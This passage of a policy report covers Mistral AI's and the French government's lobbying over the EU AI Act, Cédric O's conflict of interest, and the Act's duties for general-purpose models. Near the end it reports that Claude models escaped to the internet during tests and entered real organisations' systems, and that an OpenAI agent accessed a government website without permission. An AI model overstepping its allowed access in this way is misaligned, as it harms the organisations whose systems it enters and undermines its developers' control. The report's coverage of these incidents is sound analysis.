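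Ministers have since accepted part of this. Le Hénanff told the Assemblée nationale in May 2026 that France's many efforts to support digital technology may have lacked coherence. She pointed to a circular of February 2026 that sets new rules on when ministries should build software and when they should buy it, which answers one of the auditors' complaints. On the organisation of the strategy the response looks weaker. According to Valentin, the coordinator's post stood empty from July 2025 until March 2026. (He attributes this observation to the auditors, who cannot have made it, since they published four months before the post was filled. The vacancy itself is a fair criticism.)

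### The June 2026 plan and the 2027 election

On 16 June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million for AI. *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says the money is for infrastructure, computing power, research, companies and industry. The funding runs to 2030, according to EFE's *Francia invertirá 655 millones de euros adicionales en IA hasta 2030* (2026), so it averages roughly €145 million a year. Three months after the announcement, Mistral raised more than four times the full €655 million.

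Lecornu's other announcements may matter more because they make the state a customer. France's domestic intelligence service would end its contract with Palantir and use the French company ChapsVision instead. The state would also give about a million employees a common AI assistant, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026). The government calls the assistant "sovereign". Valentin asked whose servers it would run on and whether they had SecNumCloud certification, the French security standard for cloud services. He was right to ask, because running a French model on an American company's servers would leave the state dependent on that company, even if the model's weights were open.

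Valentin belongs to a right-wing party allied with Marine Le Pen's, and his question suggests how the opposition can use AI as an issue in the campaign for the April 2027 presidential election. He objects that Mistral's main investors are not European, and Le Pen says its models are months behind American ones. Both argue that Macron has not met his own standard, but neither rejects the goal of a French champion.

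Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term, and his successor will control much of what he promised. The Fouju campus is due to open a year after the election, Bpifrance's €10 billion runs to 2029, and Lecornu's €655 million to 2030.

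## How Mistral and the French government lobbied over the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and its duties apply in stages. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, to regulate AI according to how it was used. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had heavy duties and one selling a spam filter almost none, whatever technology they used. ChatGPT then showed that a single model could be used in both products. *ChatGPT, et après ?*, a report for the French parliament (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), describes how the European Parliament and the member states added a second part to the law, with rules for the models themselves and stricter ones for the most powerful.

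The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for what negotiators at first called foundation models. These models can do many kinds of task, and companies can build them into many products. Mistral made only these models in 2023, so a law on them concerned it directly, while a law on uses such as recruitment software would mostly have concerned its customers.

### Regulating models or their uses

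Mensch wanted the law to return to regulating uses of AI rather than the models themselves. In a November 2023 post on X, he compared a model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware. Governments penalize the malware without restricting the language. He argued that if the makers of finished products had to meet safety rules, they would demand models they could control, and developers would compete to supply them. He also opposed limits on open releases, telling Henshall of *Time*, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models."

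Cédric O, a former digital minister who co-founded Mistral, made a similar case under oath to a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). Borrowing an example from the French engineer Luc Julia, O said that the law doesn't regulate hammers but forbids hitting people with them. He saw no sense in regulating AI models for their power, since equally powerful ones might serve weather forecasters, a drug laboratory or an app that suggests cat videos. He thought the paperwork was no problem for Mistral, which had raised a lot of money, but a real problem for small startups.

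Cyrielle Chatelain, the Green deputy questioning him, replied that a hammer doesn't decide where to strike. She was thinking of the algorithms that select what people see on social platforms. Her reply also applies to language models, because training largely determines what a model will refuse to do and what it tends to get wrong.

Supporters of rules for models also had a practical argument. If a model has learned from its training text to mark down applicants with foreign names, or helps anyone who asks to break into a computer network, every product that relies on it may have the same fault. A ten-person company that rents the model over the internet has not seen the training data, cannot retrain the model, and probably has nobody who would recognise the danger. A law on uses alone would make that company responsible. It is cheaper for the developer to check the model once, and the developer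 can repair it.

Customers who have a model's weights can fix some of its faults, so small users of Mistral's open models are less helpless than users of a closed service. But criminals can also use the weights to remove the model's refusals, and rules on commercial products will not stop them. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a model can cause serious harm without a careless business customer in between. If it can't, Mensch's position is the more efficient one.

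### The joint paper and the December deal

The European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models on 14 June 2023. On 30 June more than 150 executives, including Cédric O, protested in an open letter. The text then went through trilogues, closed negotiations between the Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Spain, which was chairing the Council, proposed a tiered approach with stricter rules for more powerful models, and the talks made some progress until France, Germany and Italy objected in November. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) calls this a U-turn made "under pressure from their domestic AI companies". The German company was Aleph Alpha.

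On Saturday 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarises. They argued that the risks came from applications, not the technology, so developers should follow a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act. Developers would publish a technical data sheet for each model, with its intended uses and the results of any bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines, and sanctions would come only after repeated breaches.

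The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the code would cover large and small developers but bind only those that signed it, so it is unclear what was mandatory. Three days before the paper, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said that leaving the details to later decisions might break the deadlock, but that he did not want to do it. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that an Act that did not cover foundation models would be a historic failure.

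The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers and weakened the duties. The last trilogue opened on 6 December and ended late on 8 December with a deal that included binding rules for models. Three days later, in Toulouse, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France kept objecting for some weeks, but on 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text. The Parliament passed it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and it came into force on 1 August.

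### Cédric O's two roles

O was treasurer of Macron's 2017 campaign, then his adviser, and served as digital minister from March 2019 to May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. His biography at PRAIRIE, a Paris research institute, also lists him as a member of the government's expert committee on AI, of which Mensch was also a member. He therefore spent several months advising the government on AI while representing a company with a direct interest in government policy.

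According to PYMNTS, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly said during questions to the government in December 2023 that O and Mistral had influenced the French position to weaken the Act. She also cited press reports of O's "spectacular enrichment". According to those reports, his founding shares cost €176 and were worth about €23 million after Mistral's second funding round.

O certainly lobbied for the position France took, and the timing fits her account. But the government had its own reasons to protect a national champion, and Germany and Italy took the same position though neither had a former minister at Mistral. O probably helped, but it is much less certain that France would have accepted the Spanish text without him.

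A former French minister who wants to join a company within three years of leaving office needs an opinion from the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), the state ethics authority. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) concerns the education company O founded after Mistral, but it shows how the limits on former ministers work. Until 19 May 2025, O could not lobby the departments he had run or work for them. He also could not approach former fellow ministers still in office, or former staff in public posts, for three years after he had last worked with them.

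The list does not include the president, the European Commission or the European Parliament. Conditions like these would have left O free to lobby most of the people who wrote the AI Act. The authority says its opinion relies on information O supplied and covers only the activity he described.

In June 2024 the authority confirmed that it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). The case came up again in February 2026, when deputies questioned Jean Maïa, the authority's president, about his reappointment. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), the deputy Philippe Latombe asked about an unnamed former digital minister who had become a shareholder, adviser and lobbyist for a well-known French AI company, a description that fits O. Maïa answered that the case raised the question of whether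 the authority could enforce its own conditions, and said it had just adopted a plan to improve its compliance checks. Most of the authority's work depends on such checks, because it bans fewer than 10% of moves to the private sector and attaches conditions to 75%. *Portes tournantes*, a guide to the revolving door by the campaign group Observatoire des multinationales, describes the rules as weak and easy to get around.

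O told the inquiry that his positions had not changed "one iota" since he was a minister, and offered to send quotations. He said the disputed rules on models only entered the text in September 2023, long after he had left office. That date is wrong, because he had already signed a letter against such rules in June. He may well have been consistent, but that answers only part of the complaint, because someone can sincerely hold an opinion for years and still have a conflict of interest once they stand to profit from it. Chatelain told him that people do not speak in quite the same way for a company as for the state.

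O also sued the musician Bertrand Burgalat for defamation. *The Cédric O vs. Bertrand Burgalat Trial* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the court acquitted Burgalat. A defendant in France can win a defamation case by showing good faith, so the acquittal does not by itself establish that what Burgalat said was true.

### The Microsoft deal

Mistral announced its partnership with Microsoft on 26 February 2024, after the ambassadors had approved the Act but before the Parliament's final vote. Some members of the Parliament were furious. They had been told all autumn that strict rules would crush Europe's independent champions, and now one of those champions had Microsoft as a partner and investor. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act, said that the argument about European champions looked like a front for American big tech and that Europe's regulators had been played. The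 Commission said it would examine the deal.

Microsoft's stake would be tiny, and a contract signed in February is weak evidence that Microsoft was behind the lobbying in November. Mistral also had its own good reasons to oppose the rules. The members had a stronger complaint about what they had been told, because France had presented Mistral as an alternative to the American companies when Mistral was about to depend on one of them to reach customers.

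### What the law requires of models

Every developer of a general-purpose model has four main duties under the Act. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The law firm DDG points out that Recital 106 extends the copyright duty to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained.

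Open releases are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Apache 2.0 meets that test, but Mistral's non-production licence does not. The copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory for open models.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their developers must test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not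 pose systemic risk. The Commission can also add models below the threshold to the class. O overstated the burden when he told the inquiry that large models need "authorisation", since developers do not have to wait for permission.

A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need 6 × 123 billion, or 738 billion, operations per token if it had 123 billion parameters, the size of Mistral Large 2. It would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 13.6 trillion tokens, so training it on 10 trillion would keep it under.

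For a mixture-of-experts model, the compute estimate uses active parameters. Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion, or 52 billion by the broader count, so it would reach the threshold after training on 32 to 34 trillion tokens. As a rough check, 5.5 million chip-hours of training at 500 trillion useful operations per second per chip would come to 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. If the chips ran somewhat faster, Large 4 would exceed it, and Mistral would then get no exemption for publishing the weights.

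### What Mistral and France obtained

| | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Code of conduct | Duties in the law, with a code to help developers meet them |
| Information | Public data sheet for each model | Documentation for authorities and customers, public training summary |
| Most powerful models | Same code for large and small developers | Extra duties, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
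| Sanctions | Only after repeated breaches | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

France and Mistral lost on the main point, since the Act regulates models as well as uses. *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation*, a page by the AI auditing company BABL AI, describes the outcome as enforceable rules with penalties, which the three governments had tried to avoid. France and Mistral did better on the details, since the threshold was high enough in 2023 to spare everything Mistral had released, and the exemption for open models suited how the company worked. Chatelain remarked to O that the Act had not stopped Mistral from doing very well. He answered that Mistral was older than the Act, and that a better question was whether anyone could have founded it afterwards. She pointed out that people were founding AI companies in France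 every day.

### The code of practice and the delays

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the Commission had published a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers do not have to sign it, but following it is the simplest way to show that they comply with the law. Mistral signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

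In the same month that it promised to follow the Act's rules, Mistral joined Airbus, ASML and about 40 other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused, but in November 2025 it proposed delaying the duties on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and education. Those duties were due to start in August 2026. ActuIA reported in June 2026 that they would now start in December 2027 for recruitment and other personnel software.

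The result is nearly the reverse of what Mensch argued for in 2023. The rules on models are in force, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break them, while companies that use AI in risky ways have more time to comply. O told the inquiry that he regretted this delay, especially for products aimed at children, even though the rules would make business harder for his own company, which sells educational AI to parents.

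In its policy playbook for Europe, Mistral AI asks the EU not to apply new rules until the standards and guidelines for them exist, to define the systemic-risk thresholds more clearly, and to remove overlaps with privacy law. It also wants developers of general-purpose models to have access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Comte and Crofts (2026) report that Mensch also met Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, on 24 February 2026 and told her that fair competition in AI depends on access to electricity and good data.

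### Fear, monopoly and negligence

By 2026 Mensch was arguing more with his American competitors than with Brussels. In June he accused them of "fear marketing", according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for regulation, and Mensch said they were doing so only to stop others from catching up and so entrench their monopolies.

The suspicion is reasonable, because safety tests and lawyers cost a company with billions in revenue relatively little, and a rule that slows everyone down favours whoever is ahead. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down developing its most advanced models, and OpenAI and nearly all the other American developers agreed. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Dario a raison »*, asked why the companies were suddenly so united. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council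 of science advisers, told them to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic".

People who think the risks are real reply that a company can profit from a warning that is also true. They can point to events that make poor marketing, and *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) lists several of them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered real organisations' systems in three cases. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without permission. An Anthropic researcher, who had no monopoly to protect, resigned, saying that the AI companies were "gambling with our lives". On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety standards. The EU's rules are also a poor tool for entrenching a monopoly, since their heaviest duties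 fall on the largest models. That could change as computing gets cheaper and smaller companies reach the threshold, which was one of O's objections to it.

Mensch's account shifted slightly that month. On 29 September he told CNBC that the US debate on safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He accepted that AI agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, and said that companies need monitoring systems to contain them, which Mistral supplies to its customers. Mistral had no plans to slow its research.

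This argument is more serious than the charge of fear marketing, because on this view the incidents were real and the companies were to blame. It is also harder to reconcile with regulating only uses. The Claude models entered other organisations' systems while their developer was testing them, before any customer was involved, so a law on customers' products would not have applied. Mensch could answer that testing an agent with internet access is itself a use, and that ordinary liability law covers it. But if developers can be negligent with their own models, requiring them to test carefully and report incidents seems a fairly direct remedy, and the AI Act already does this.

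Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports that in October Mensch again played down apocalyptic risks and predicted that Mistral would catch up with the Americans within months. If it does, training its models will very probably have taken well over 10²⁵ operations, and Mistral will have to give the Commission the same risk assessments as the competitors he calls negligent.
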